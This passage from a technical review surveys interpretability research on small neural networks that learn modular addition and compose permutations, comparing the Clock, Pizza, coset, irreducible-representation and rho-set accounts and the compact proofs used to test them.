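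where $r_i$ is the width of rectangle i and $I_i$ is the stretch of phases it covers. A further term allows for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

Computing this bound requires only the weights, and the amount of computation grows with the number of units rather than the number of input pairs. Relative to the average size of the integral, the bound was 0.48 to 0.70 for the main network's four frequencies. A value of 1 or more would be useless, because always guessing zero does as well. The actual errors were only 0.03 to 0.05, so the proof explains only part of why the approximation is good. It also doesn't prove that the whole network adds correctly, because it leaves out smaller terms in the logits.

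In 100 of 151 networks, every unit had matching input and output frequencies. In those networks, the actual errors were below 0.1 for 82 per cent of the frequencies.

He and colleagues found the same doubled and evenly spread phases in their two-layer networks, and tested what the ReLU contributes by replacing it after training. The network still got every sum right with |x| or x² in its place, but accuracy fell to about 4 per cent with x or x³, no better than guessing among 23 answers. Evenly spread phases cancel the odd part of the ReLU, so the network needs only the even part, |x|/2.

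Their analysis with x² also shows that a Pizza-like factor becomes $\cos^2(w(a-b)/2)$ when a network uses every frequency. Multiplying it out produces waves that peak at c = 2a and c = 2b, which are the flaw in the flawed indicator function mentioned earlier. When a and b differ, these false peaks are half as high as the true one, so the network still outputs the right answer.

A network can use Pizza's averaging and still produce logits that look like Clock's, so classifying algorithms by their outputs can mislead. In the networks of Yip and colleagues, the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance of the logits and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent, even though attention was fixed. For the absolute-value part of the ReLU alone, the order was reversed, with Pizza explaining 99 per cent and Clock 85 per cent. The main explanation is that most units have a weaker second wave at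 twice the main frequency. This wave boosts the logits where the Pizza factor is small, as the partner circles do, and makes them depend less on a − b. These networks had much weaker weight decay than those of Zhong and colleagues, which may be why the second wave survived.

A good fit is also weak evidence because the Clock and Pizza formulas fit each other's logits well. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from the Pizza formula and found that Clock's cosines explained 81 per cent of the variance. The reverse fit was equally good. They therefore measured how much the Pizza terms improved a fit that already included the Clock terms. The gain was 0.19 for the artificial Pizza logits, but never more than 0.0012 for their own networks, which added modulo 31. Distance irrelevance in those networks was at least 0.976. They concluded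 that none of the networks used Pizza.

### Approximate cosets and remainders

If networks learn unrelated algorithms for a task this simple, a researcher can learn little about one network by interpreting another. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are versions of one general procedure.

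McCracken and colleagues model their account on the *Chinese remainder theorem*. If n is a product of factors that share no divisor greater than 1, the remainders of a number on division by each factor determine the number modulo n. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number modulo 91 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. Each remainder specifies a coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets. A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, so they loosened the definition of a coset.

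McCracken and colleagues start from units whose input is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, both of frequency f. Arranging the numbers around a circle in steps of d, where fd = 1 modulo n, makes each wave complete one cycle per trip around the circle. For frequency 2 modulo 7, the step is 4 and the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. A cosine of frequency 2 is positive at 3, 0 and 4, which are neighbours on the circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an *approximate coset*. If f shares a factor with n, some numbers share the same place on the circle, and these form an exact coset.

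In the proposed algorithm, units of each frequency respond to approximate cosets that contain the right answer, and adding their outputs identifies the number that the frequencies agree on. The number of frequencies needs to grow only logarithmically with n. For n = 59, the theorem implies that five randomly chosen frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than 0.5 over every wrong one, with at least 90 per cent probability. But the theorem assumes that logits are plain sums of cosines, so it leaves out the factor that distinguishes Pizza from Clock.

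The experiments measured how well waves fit the inputs of individual units, and whether a network stayed accurate after the fitted waves replaced those inputs. The waves fit well and the networks stayed accurate across many training settings, in transformers with fixed or ordinary attention and in *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), networks of ReLU layers without attention. Separate waves in a and b were enough in the first layer, but the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

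These fits support the wave description more directly than the coset description. A single wave passed through a ReLU is always positive on a run of neighbours, and the definition sets no useful limit on the length of that run. Results modulo 66 are better evidence for cosets, because there the networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that their account extends to other groups, including permutation groups, where Stander and colleagues had found exact cosets. They also acknowledge that the account leaves out how the weights compute the waves, and that Clock and Pizza circuits can do this very differently.

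### A torus, a disc and a circle

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025), many of the same researchers make the stronger claim that networks with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention implement the same algorithm. They studied all the first-layer units that share a frequency as a group, using the units' values before the ReLU.

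Two independent angles, one for a and one for b, describe a point on a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut. In four dimensions, the point's coordinates are $(\cos wa,\sin wa,\cos wb,\sin wb)$. Modular addition maps the torus to a circle, because the angle-addition identities combine these four coordinates into the point $(\cos w(a+b),\ \sin w(a+b))$.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues hypothesize that all the networks approximate this map and differ only in their intermediate shapes. They prove that if every unit's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, the phases determine the first shape. Units with independent phases for a and b preserve the whole torus. If the two phases are equal in every unit, the units preserve only the sums $\cos wa+\cos wb$ and $\sin wa+\sin wb$. These sums fill a disc and are twice the midpoints that Pizza uses.

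Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and applied PCA to the frequency they plotted for each. Both showed the same disc, with two components explaining over 99 per cent of the variance. An MLP that received the embeddings of a and b side by side, without adding them, needed four components of about equal size, as a torus would. The researchers also recorded which pair (a, b) activated each unit most strongly in 703 networks of each type. If a unit's phases for a and b are equal, that pair lies where a = b. The distributions of these pairs differed by 0.03 between the two attention types and by 0.17 or more between each of them and the side-by-side MLP, on a distance measure that is zero for identical distributions. Counts of the holes in each layer's shape gave a similar result, with mostly discs in the first layer of the attention networks and circles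 emerging later.

This undermines the idea that Clock and Pizza are two cleanly separate kinds of network. If ordinary attention had finished adding the angles, the Clock network's ReLU layer would have received a circle, but it received a disc. The survey also complicates the older tests. The MLPs that took their inputs side by side had high distance irrelevance even though they had no attention layer to multiply anything, so a high score can be evidence against Pizza without establishing that a network uses Clock. The networks of Sager and colleagues also took their inputs side by side.

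Yet the new account describes the distinction more coarsely without eliminating it. Its theorem assumes that each unit's input is a wave in a plus a separate wave in b, which excludes Clock because such a sum can't contain the product of the two waves. In the networks with ordinary attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some first-layer units that did contain waves in a + b, and they describe attention as a weak source of multiplication. Gradient symmetricity still separated the two attention types strongly, with a distance of 0.77 between their distributions, although it misclassified some individual networks. The finer description also predicts mistakes that the torus map doesn't. When only one circle was left, the original Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

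## Composing permutations: irreducible representations or cosets

Researchers who studied modular addition agreed that the networks used waves but disagreed about how the networks combined them. With permutations, two teams disagreed about whether the natural basis describes the computation at all. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that small networks compose permutations by multiplying the matrices of irreducible representations (irreps). Stander and colleagues recreated their set-up and concluded that the networks use cosets, and that the irreps appear as a side effect.

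The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S₅. The network described at the start, which has a single ReLU layer, takes two permutations, a and b, and must output ab, which here means a followed by b. Because the order matters, a and b have separate embeddings. Both teams trained the network with weight decay on 40 per cent of the 14,400 possible pairs, and it grokked after tens of thousands of passes.

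### Composition as matrix multiplication

S₅ has seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The sign irrep and the *standard irrep* matter most here. The standard irrep uses 4×4 matrices and is the five-object version of the triangle irrep. Its character for a permutation is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus 1.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network picks one or more irreps ρ and does the following for each:

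1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The ReLU layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, the output weights compute the character tr ρ(abc⁻¹).

As in modular addition, the output weights can do the last step with a weighted sum that gives the right answer the highest score. In the standard irrep, the right answer scores 4 and the best wrong answers score 2. These wrong answers differ from the right one by a single swap, which leaves three objects in place. Adding the sign character with equal weight increases the gap between the right answer and the best wrong answer from 2 to 3. The sign irrep can't solve the task alone, because 60 permutations share each sign.

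Modular addition is a special case. Its irrep matrices $\rho_k(x)$ are the rotations by $w_kx$ described earlier, with $w_k=2\pi k/n$, so the three steps give:

$$\mathrm{tr}\,[\rho_k(a)\rho_k(b)\rho_k(-c)]=2\cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

These are the cosines that Nanda and colleagues found in the logits, up to the factor of 2. Their network's use of trigonometry is therefore one instance of a method that works for every finite group.

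### The evidence for irreps

Chughtai and colleagues first compared the logits with the character of each irrep, over every combination of a, b and c. The correlation was 0.77 with the standard character, 0.51 with the sign character and zero with the others. Together, the standard and sign characters explained 84.8 per cent of the variance of the logits. When they kept only these two, the test loss fell by 70 per cent.

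The embeddings are even sparser, with the standard irrep explaining 93.0 per cent of each embedding and the sign irrep 6.95 per cent. An irrep of dimension d explains about d²/120 of a random embedding, so these two together would explain only 14 per cent of it.

In the ReLU layer, 119 units used only the standard irrep, seven used only the sign irrep, and two never switched on. The researchers split the activations of the 119 standard units into three parts, which depend on ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab) respectively, and a remainder. The ρ(ab) part explained only 11.3 per cent of the variance, but removing it raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of uniform guessing. Removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) parts made no difference. After a change of axes, the researchers could read the matrix ρ(ab) off the activations almost exactly.

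For the sign irrep, they showed how the multiplication works. If s and t are the signs of a and b, then

$$|s+t|-|s-t|=2st,$$

and two ReLU units are enough for each absolute value. They had no such explanation for the standard irrep. The ordinary way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 separate products, and Chughtai and colleagues left open how the ReLU layer could produce them. They suspected that the network had found some more efficient method.

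They repeated the analysis on seven groups, with both transformers and networks without attention, and found the same pattern. The irreps a network used depended on its random starting weights. In 50 runs on S₅, networks most often learned the sign and standard irreps, sometimes learned others, and never learned the six-dimensional one. So an analyst who knows a group's irreps has a list of candidates, but can't tell from that list which ones a particular network will use.

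### A unit that tests for one coset

Stander and colleagues also started from irreps and quickly saw the same sparseness. They changed their minds after looking at histograms of each unit's input before the ReLU. This input is the sum of a *left value* L(a), which depends only on a, and a *right value* R(b), which depends only on b. For one unit, each value was almost constant on every coset of a 20-element subgroup, so 120 permutations produced only a few distinct values. Most other units had the same property for some subgroup.

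They give an idealised example. Let H₁ be the 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place, and H₅ the 24 that leave object 5 in place. The permutations that send 1 to the same position j form a coset of H₁. Those that send the same j to 5 form a coset of H₅. The unit assigns one value to each coset:

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L(a) if a sends 1 to j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
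| R(b) if b sends j to 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The product ab sends 1 to 5 exactly when a sends 1 to some position and b sends that position to 5. Both values then come from the same column and cancel. For instance, if a sends 1 to 2 and b sends 2 to 5, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. If b sends 4 to 5 instead, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The sum is zero exactly when ab sends 1 to 5.

The ReLU loses part of this information because it also turns negative sums into zero. The unit outputs zero for 60 per cent of all pairs, and only a third of those pairs have a product that sends 1 to 5. When the unit fires, however, the product never sends 1 to 5, so the output weights can lower the logits of all candidates that do. A second unit with the opposite signs fires when the sum is negative, and the two outputs add up to |L(a) + R(b)|.

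There are 25 tests of this kind, one for each pair of an object and a destination, and together their results identify the product. Networks can run similar tests with other subgroups. The sign circuit is the simplest case, and the two teams agree on it because the even and odd permutations are themselves cosets.

Chughtai and colleagues had also come across cosets when they plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, which places similar high-dimensional points close together in a plane. The points formed clusters that matched the cosets of a 12-element subgroup, but the subgroup changed from run to run. Because t-SNE is partly random, they thought it hard to say whether the clusters meant anything.

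### Measuring concentration on cosets

To test all the units, Stander and colleagues defined a score for a function f on the group and a subgroup H:

$$C_H(f)=\frac{\sum_{gH}\mathrm{Var}\,[f|_{gH}]}{\mathrm{Var}\,[f]}.$$

The numerator adds up the variance of f within each coset. The score is 0 if f is constant on every coset. If f is unrelated to the cosets, its variance within each one is close to its overall variance, so the score is roughly the number of cosets, which is 5 for H₁ and 6 for the 20-element subgroup.

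A score below 1 is therefore a strict condition, since with five cosets it requires the coset to explain more than 80 per cent of the variance. S₅ has only 156 subgroups, so the researchers could try them all and keep the lowest score for each unit. Such a search has to exclude the subgroup that contains only the identity, because its cosets have one member each and every function is constant on them.

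Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and another 100 on the 720 permutations of six objects. Over 99.2 per cent of the units scored below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below 10⁻⁶. Chance can't explain scores this low, even with 156 subgroups to choose from. The structure appeared during training. One unit's left values scored 2.96 for the 20-element subgroup after 100,000 steps and less than 10⁻⁵ after 130,000.

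They also removed units according to their scores. Without the units that scored 1 or more, 126 of the 128 S₅ networks kept their accuracy, and the other two fell to 99 and 98 per cent. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁵, the median network lost 24 of its 128 units, and at least three-quarters of the networks still got every answer right. So the units with coset structure are sufficient for the task. But these units are also sparse in the irrep basis, so removing the others can't show which description matches the networks' algorithm.

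### Why coset functions look like irreps

The main argument of Stander and colleagues is that a network built from cosets would pass most of the tests for irreps. It relies on a fact about the group Fourier transform. Take the function that is 1 on a subgroup H and 0 elsewhere. Its transform at an irrep ρ is the matrix

$$M=\sum_{h\in H}\rho(h).$$

Multiplying M by the matrix ρ(g) of any element g of H only reorders the terms of the sum, so ρ(g)M = M. Every column of M is therefore a vector that all the matrices of H leave unchanged. If zero is the only such vector, then M = 0, and the function contains nothing of that irrep. Moving from H to another of its cosets multiplies M by a fixed matrix, so the result is still zero. Every function that is constant on the cosets is a weighted sum of the functions for the individual cosets, so it can contain only irreps that have a nonzero vector left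 unchanged by H.

For many subgroups, few irreps remain. The table gives some of the results Stander and colleagues list for S₅, leaving out the trivial irrep, which only records the average. A and B are the two five-dimensional irreps.

| Subgroup | Size | Cosets | Irreps in its coset functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even permutations | 60 | 2 | Sign |
| Permutations that leave one object in place | 24 | 5 | Standard |
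| Frobenius group F₂₀ | 20 | 6 | B |
| Permutations that keep {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} apart | 12 | 10 | Standard, A |
| Symmetries of a pentagon | 10 | 12 | A, B, sign |

The example unit's left values average to zero, so they lie entirely in the standard irrep. A network made of such units and a few sign units would have embeddings that contain only the standard and sign irreps, which is what Chughtai and colleagues observed.

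A network that only counted shared cosets would also have logits that correlate perfectly with tr ρ(abc⁻¹), once the averages are removed. Such a network would score each candidate c by how many of the 25 cosets contain both ab and c, which is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same destination. This equals the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which is the standard character of abc⁻¹ plus 1. For other subgroups, Stander and colleagues show that the count can still correlate with a character, though not always perfectly.

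The same goes for the evidence from the ReLU layer. The results of the 25 tests are the entries of the 5×5 permutation matrix of ab, and a change of basis splits that matrix into the trivial and standard irreps. An analyst could therefore recover ρ(ab) from a coset network, and removing ρ(ab) would ruin its answers.

Even the small share of variance that ρ(ab) explains is what a coset unit would produce:

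| Part of the activations | Example coset unit | Standard units in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(a) | 38.8% | 39.6% |
| ρ(b) | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| ρ(ab) | 11.8% | 11.3% |
| Remainder | 10.6% | 12.1% |

This close match doesn't favour cosets over irreps. In the same type of network, Chughtai and colleagues found an average ρ(ab) share of between 9 and 13 per cent for all seven groups, including addition modulo 113, which has no useful cosets. The match does show that such figures can arise without a general method for multiplying matrices.

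### Interventions on the coset circuit

Since both descriptions fit the recorded activity, Stander and colleagues changed parts of the networks and measured the average effect over 128 runs on S₅:

| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of the left values | 0% | 22.39 |
| Reverse the sign of the right values | 0% | 22.36 |
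| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace ReLU by absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Add noise with mean −1 and variance 1 | 98% | 0.0021 |
| Add noise with mean 1 and variance 1 | 88% | 0.029 |

These results all agree with the coset account. Reversing one sign stops the left and right values from cancelling on the correct pairs, but reversing both does not. An absolute value activation lets each unit perform the clean test that otherwise takes two ReLU units. Noise with a positive mean does more damage than noise with a negative mean because it makes units fire when they should output zero.

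But several of the changes would have the same effect on a network that multiplied matrices. Reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged, because (−ρ(a))(−ρ(b)) = ρ(ab). Reversing one sign gives −ρ(ab), so the right answer scores lowest, which explains why the loss is far worse than guessing. Swapping the embeddings would disable any network that stores a and b along different directions.

Stander and colleagues considered the success of the absolute value especially hard to reconcile with the irrep account. But the modulo-23 networks of He and colleagues also kept working with an absolute value, although they had no exact cosets to use. The sign circuit of Chughtai and colleagues also computes its product from absolute values. The interventions rule out some simple alternatives, but they don't decide between cosets and irreps. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation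 networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed an account that combines the two, and they got similar results on a network that the coset account could not fit.

### What is left of the irrep account

Apart from the sign irrep, Stander and colleagues could not replicate two of the claims. They found no evidence that the embeddings or output weights work as a look-up table of irrep matrices, and none that the ReLU layer multiplies such matrices. They also list observations that, in their view, the irrep account can't explain, besides the effect of the absolute value:

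- Left and right values are almost constant on cosets. Matrix multiplication gives no reason for this.
- Subgroups and irreps do not correspond one to one. S₅ has 156 subgroups and seven irreps, and for permutations of 12 objects the numbers are over 10 billion and 77. Units that use the pentagon subgroup concentrate on irrep A in some runs and on irrep B in others. The irrep account treats these as different circuits, although Stander and colleagues found that they behave identically.
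- Units that test for the same coset have similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. For units that share only the type of subgroup, and often the irrep, the average is about zero.

The near-constant values are the best evidence on this list, because they are precise, almost universal and easy to miss in the irrep basis. The zero correlation is weaker evidence. Different entries of one irrep matrix are orthogonal, so two units can use the same irrep and still have uncorrelated output weights. The correlation of 0.81 is harder to explain without cosets.

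The two accounts are also closer than the dispute suggests. In the example unit, L(a) is a weighted sum of the first row of a's permutation matrix, and R(b) is a weighted sum of the last column of b's. Multiplying that row by that column gives the entry that records whether ab sends 1 to 5. The unit obtains information about the same entry by comparing two positions rather than adding up five products. In this respect, Chughtai and colleagues correctly identified what the layer computes, but they were wrong, or at least too quick, about how it does so.

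Their main observation was that weights and activations concentrate on particular irreps, and Stander and colleagues confirmed it. Cosets alone do not explain this concentration. A function that is constant on the cosets of the pentagon subgroup could mix irreps A, B and sign in any proportion, yet the trained units concentrate on one of the two five-dimensional irreps. In general, a unit's values on its cosets make all irreps but one cancel out. Stander and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why.

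Later work further supports both descriptions. McCracken, Wei and colleagues, in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, report exact and approximate coset circuits in networks that compose the rotations and reflections of regular polygons. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the irrep account to modular multiplication, where some elements have no inverse. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied two-layer networks with a squaring activation instead of a ReLU. They proved that, for any finite group, an idealised form of training almost surely makes each unit's weights converge to a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, where that differs).

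## A third account of permutation networks, tested by proof

Wu and colleagues looked for a description that explains both why a unit's values are constant on cosets, which irreps don't explain, and why each unit concentrates on a single irrep, which cosets don't explain. They kept the task and the network of the two earlier papers. A single irrep allows many functions, and they examined which of these the units use.

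### Vectors that an irrep only shuffles

A permutation matrix rearranges the five vectors (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and so on among themselves. Subtracting their average from each leaves v₁ = (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2) and four similar vectors, v₂ to v₅. The entries of each add up to zero, so all five lie in the four-dimensional space on which the standard irrep acts. They have equal lengths, and any two are about 104° apart, so they are the corners of a four-dimensional counterpart of the tetrahedron. A typical vector in this space has 120 different images under the 120 permutations, but each of these five is only ever sent to one of the five.

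Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors that an irrep ρ permutes a *ρ-set*. They extracted such sets directly from trained weights. Networks that composed permutations of four objects contained a ρ-set in the shape of a tetrahedron, and networks that composed the even permutations of five objects contained one in the shape of an icosahedron.

Each unit is tied to two vectors from the set, v and v′, and to a *projection vector* p. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, its values are:

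$$L(a)=v^{\top}\rho(a)\,p,\qquad R(b)=-p^{\top}\rho(b)\,v',\qquad \text{output weight for } c:\ -v^{\top}\rho(c)\,v'.$$

If p = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), v = v₁ and v′ = v₅, this is the example unit of the coset account. L(a) is the entry of p at the position where a sends 1, and R(b) is minus the entry of p at the position that b sends to 5. The output weight is −0.8 for candidates that send 1 to 5 and 0.2 for all others.

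To find this structure, Wu and colleagues first wrote each unit's left values, right values and output weights as weighted sums of the entries of one irrep, with the coefficients in matrices A, B and C. They guessed that C is proportional to BA, by analogy with the matched phases that Yip and colleagues had found in modular addition, and confirmed this from the weights. All three matrices also had rank one, so two vectors specified each one. One of these vectors was nearly the same for every unit, which gave p. The others formed tight clusters whose centres formed a ρ-set. A later proof by He and colleagues showed that, in their idealised training with a squaring activation, the corresponding matrices become rank one and align across layers in this way.

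### A circuit of 25 units

A complete circuit has a unit for every ordered pair of vectors from the set B, including each vector paired with itself. (Trained networks often have several units for one pair, scaled so that every pair contributes equally.) The circuit's logit for c is:

$$f(c\mid a,b)=-\sum_{v,v'\in B} v^{\top}\rho(c)\,v'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[v^{\top}\rho(a)\,p-p^{\top}\rho(b)\,v'\right].$$

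A change of variables simplifies this. Let s = ρ(a⁻¹)v and t = ρ(b)v′. As v runs through the set, s runs through the same set in a different order, and the same is true of v′ and t. The matrices preserve lengths and angles, so the transpose of ρ(a) is ρ(a⁻¹), and the sum becomes:

$$f(c\mid a,b)=-\sum_{s,t\in B} s^{\top}\rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,t\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[p^{\top}(s-t)\right].$$

The inputs and the candidate now appear only in the combination a⁻¹cb⁻¹ (x⁻¹zy⁻¹ in Wu and colleagues' notation), which is the identity exactly when c = ab. The right answer therefore has the same logit for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, and the highest logit among the wrong answers is also the same for every pair. Changing an input only rearranges the logits among the candidates, which Wu and colleagues call *bi-equivariance*.

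For the five vectors, the reason the right answer wins is easy to see. Let g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹. The formula reduces to:

$$f=K-\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(p_i-p_{g(i)}\right),$$

where K is the same for every candidate. If g is the identity, every term of the sum is zero. Any other permutation sends at least one position to a position with a smaller entry of p, as long as the five entries differ, and this lowers the score. With p = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), the right answer scores 8 and the best wrong answers score 6.

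These logits resemble the standard character but are not equal to it. The character gives the same score to all ten candidates for which g is a single swap, while the circuit's scores for them range from 0 to 6. Over all 120 candidates, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.73. This circuit, like one that counts shared cosets, therefore produces logits that correlate with a character without multiplying irrep matrices.

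The size of the set also explains a result that Chughtai and colleagues left unexplained. S₅ has two four-dimensional irreps, and their networks learned the standard one significantly more often than the other. The other irrep multiplies each standard matrix by the sign of the permutation. An odd permutation therefore sends v₁ to the negative of one of the five vectors, so the smallest set that the irrep permutes has ten members, the five vectors and their negatives. A complete circuit needs a number of units equal to the square of the set's size, which is 25 for the standard irrep and 100 for the other, and the network has only 128.

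Wu and colleagues found that the other irreps fit the same pattern, in which networks more often learn the irreps that need smaller sets of vectors. The six-dimensional irrep needs at least 20 vectors and therefore 400 units, and none of the 50 runs learned it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, however, that researchers discover which irreps a run has learned only after training.

### Where irreps and cosets meet

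Suppose a unit's left or right value has the form f(g) = pᵀρ(g)v, where v belongs to a ρ-set and some permutations other than the identity leave v in place. This value is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), so it is sparse in the irrep basis. It is also constant on cosets, because if h leaves v in place, then ρ(gh)v = ρ(g)ρ(h)v = ρ(g)v, so f(gh) = f(g). The permutations that leave v₁ in place are the 24 that keep object 1 where it is.

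The converse needs one more step. Suppose f uses a single irrep, so that f(g) = tr[ρ(g)A] for some matrix A, and suppose f is constant on the cosets of a subgroup H. Averaging f over each coset changes nothing, but it replaces A by ΠA, where Π is the projection onto the vectors that H leaves unchanged. If those vectors form a single line, and v is a unit vector along it, then Π = vvᵀ and

$$f(g)=\mathrm{tr}\!\left[\rho(g)\,vv^{\top}A\right]=p^{\top}\rho(g)\,v\quad\text{with } p=A^{\top}v.$$

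So a function that is both irrep-sparse and constant on cosets has the form Wu and colleagues describe. They state this for every subgroup, but in their proof they assume the single line without justifying it. That assumption holds for all the S₅ subgroups listed in the previous section, but it can fail for smaller ones. For example, a function could add a value that depends on where object 3 goes to an unrelated value that depends on where object 4 goes. This function uses only the standard irrep and is constant on the cosets of the subgroup that swaps 1 and 2, but no single pair of vectors p and v produces it. The gap doesn't affect the description of the trained units, because Wu and colleagues found by direct measurement that the units' matrices had rank one.

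For a single set of values, the new account is roughly the two old ones combined. It also specifies that the output weights follow from the input values, that all units of an irrep share p, and that every pair of vectors has a unit.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Earlier researchers had fitted two different algorithms to the same kind of network, so Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test than a good fit. They used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The researcher turns an explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and computes a lower bound on its accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation leads to a low bound. Running the network on every input would give the exact accuracy without explaining how the network works. A *compact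 proof* takes fewer steps than that, and a better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a higher bound.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Checking all 16.8 million inputs took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. A proof based on part of the explanation took about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed 95.3 per cent, and a shorter one took 2²¹ and guaranteed 70.2 per cent. The guarantee falls because a proof, unlike an ablation, has to assume the most harmful possible values for anything it doesn't explain. Small errors in several parts of a network can therefore add up and make the guarantee useless, even if they do little harm in practice.

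For the permutation networks, the program of Wu and colleagues works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that implements the ρ-set circuits exactly.
2. It computes the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer in this network. Because of bi-equivariance, one pair of inputs is enough.
3. It uses the weights to limit how far the real logits can be from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this possible error. On those pairs, the real network must be right.

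Wu and colleagues applied the program to 100 networks trained on S₅. The average guarantee was 50.4 per cent, but it was nearly 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. For 45 networks, it was at least 95 per cent. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, excluding the search for the irreps and ρ-sets, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. They ran that search several times per network and kept the result with the best guarantee, so the time saving applies to checking an explanation, not to finding one.

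Forty-five networks didn't fit the description, for one of two reasons. In some, the projection vector differed between units, which invalidates the change of variables. These networks also had larger weights and a higher loss, so training had probably reached a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no unit. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the double sum, much as the ReLU layer in modular addition approximates an integral. The average guarantee for the 55 networks with neither fault was 91.7 per cent. The account did about as well for permutations of four objects, where 48 per cent of networks didn't fit, but much worse for the even permutations of five objects, where 78 per cent didn't.

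All 100 S₅ networks passed the tests that had supported the earlier accounts, because their units were sparse in the irrep basis and constant on cosets. The best argument for Wu and colleagues' method is that the failed proofs showed them that they did not understand almost half of these networks.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a program for the coset explanation, and its guarantee was 0 per cent for every network. This is much weaker evidence against cosets than it sounds, because the program has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves open. The explanation requires a unit's left and right values to cancel when the product is in a certain coset, but doesn't specify how large their sum should be otherwise. It requires lower output weights on that coset without specifying how much lower, and it ignores the constant that the network adds to each logit. In one network that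 they examined closely, the idealised coset circuit favoured the right answer, but for every input pair the possible error was larger than the right answer's lead.

Translating an informal explanation into a program also requires assumptions, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of theirs may have been too pessimistic. Their own account also gave no meaningful guarantee when they adapted its ρ-set proof to bound the loss instead of the accuracy. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless one may only show that nobody has found a good proof. Finding a good proof takes a lot of work, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing these proofs by hand as the main obstacle to using them on larger models.

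### The coset interventions on a network without cosets

Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had offered as evidence for cosets, this time on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so the coset account can't apply. The table compares the average accuracy over 128 runs of each kind.

| Change | Addition modulo 53 | S₅ |
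|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 99.99% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 3.85% | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of the left values | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 99.69% | 100% |
| Replace ReLU by absolute value | 99.88% | 100% |
| Add noise with mean −1 and variance 1 | 83.17% | 98% |
| Add noise with mean 1 and variance 1 | 49.80% | 88% |

Noise did more damage to the modular networks, which had trained for fewer steps and started with a higher loss, but every change had an effect in the same direction as on S₅. Although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, the fact that they didn't does little to support it.

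The ρ-set formula also explains why replacing ReLU with an absolute value works. Every matrix of the irrep leaves the sum of the vectors in a ρ-set unchanged. In any irrep except the trivial one, only the zero vector has this property, so the sum is zero and the x/2 part of the ReLU cancels over the whole circuit, as it does in modular addition. The replacement therefore just doubles the circuit's logits, which lowers the loss of a network that already gives the right answers.

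### Two groups with the same characters

In 2026, an independent researcher tried to distinguish the irrep and coset accounts by changing the group. *Irreducible representations versus cosets* compares the dihedral and dicyclic groups of order 104. The dihedral group consists of the 52 rotations and 52 reflections of a regular polygon with 52 sides. The dicyclic group has the same 52 rotations, but each of its other 52 elements produces a half-turn when applied twice, whereas a reflection applied twice changes nothing. The two groups have the same *character table*, the list of all their irreps' characters, so a test that depends only on characters can't distinguish them. But their subgroups differ, and so do their irreps' matrices.

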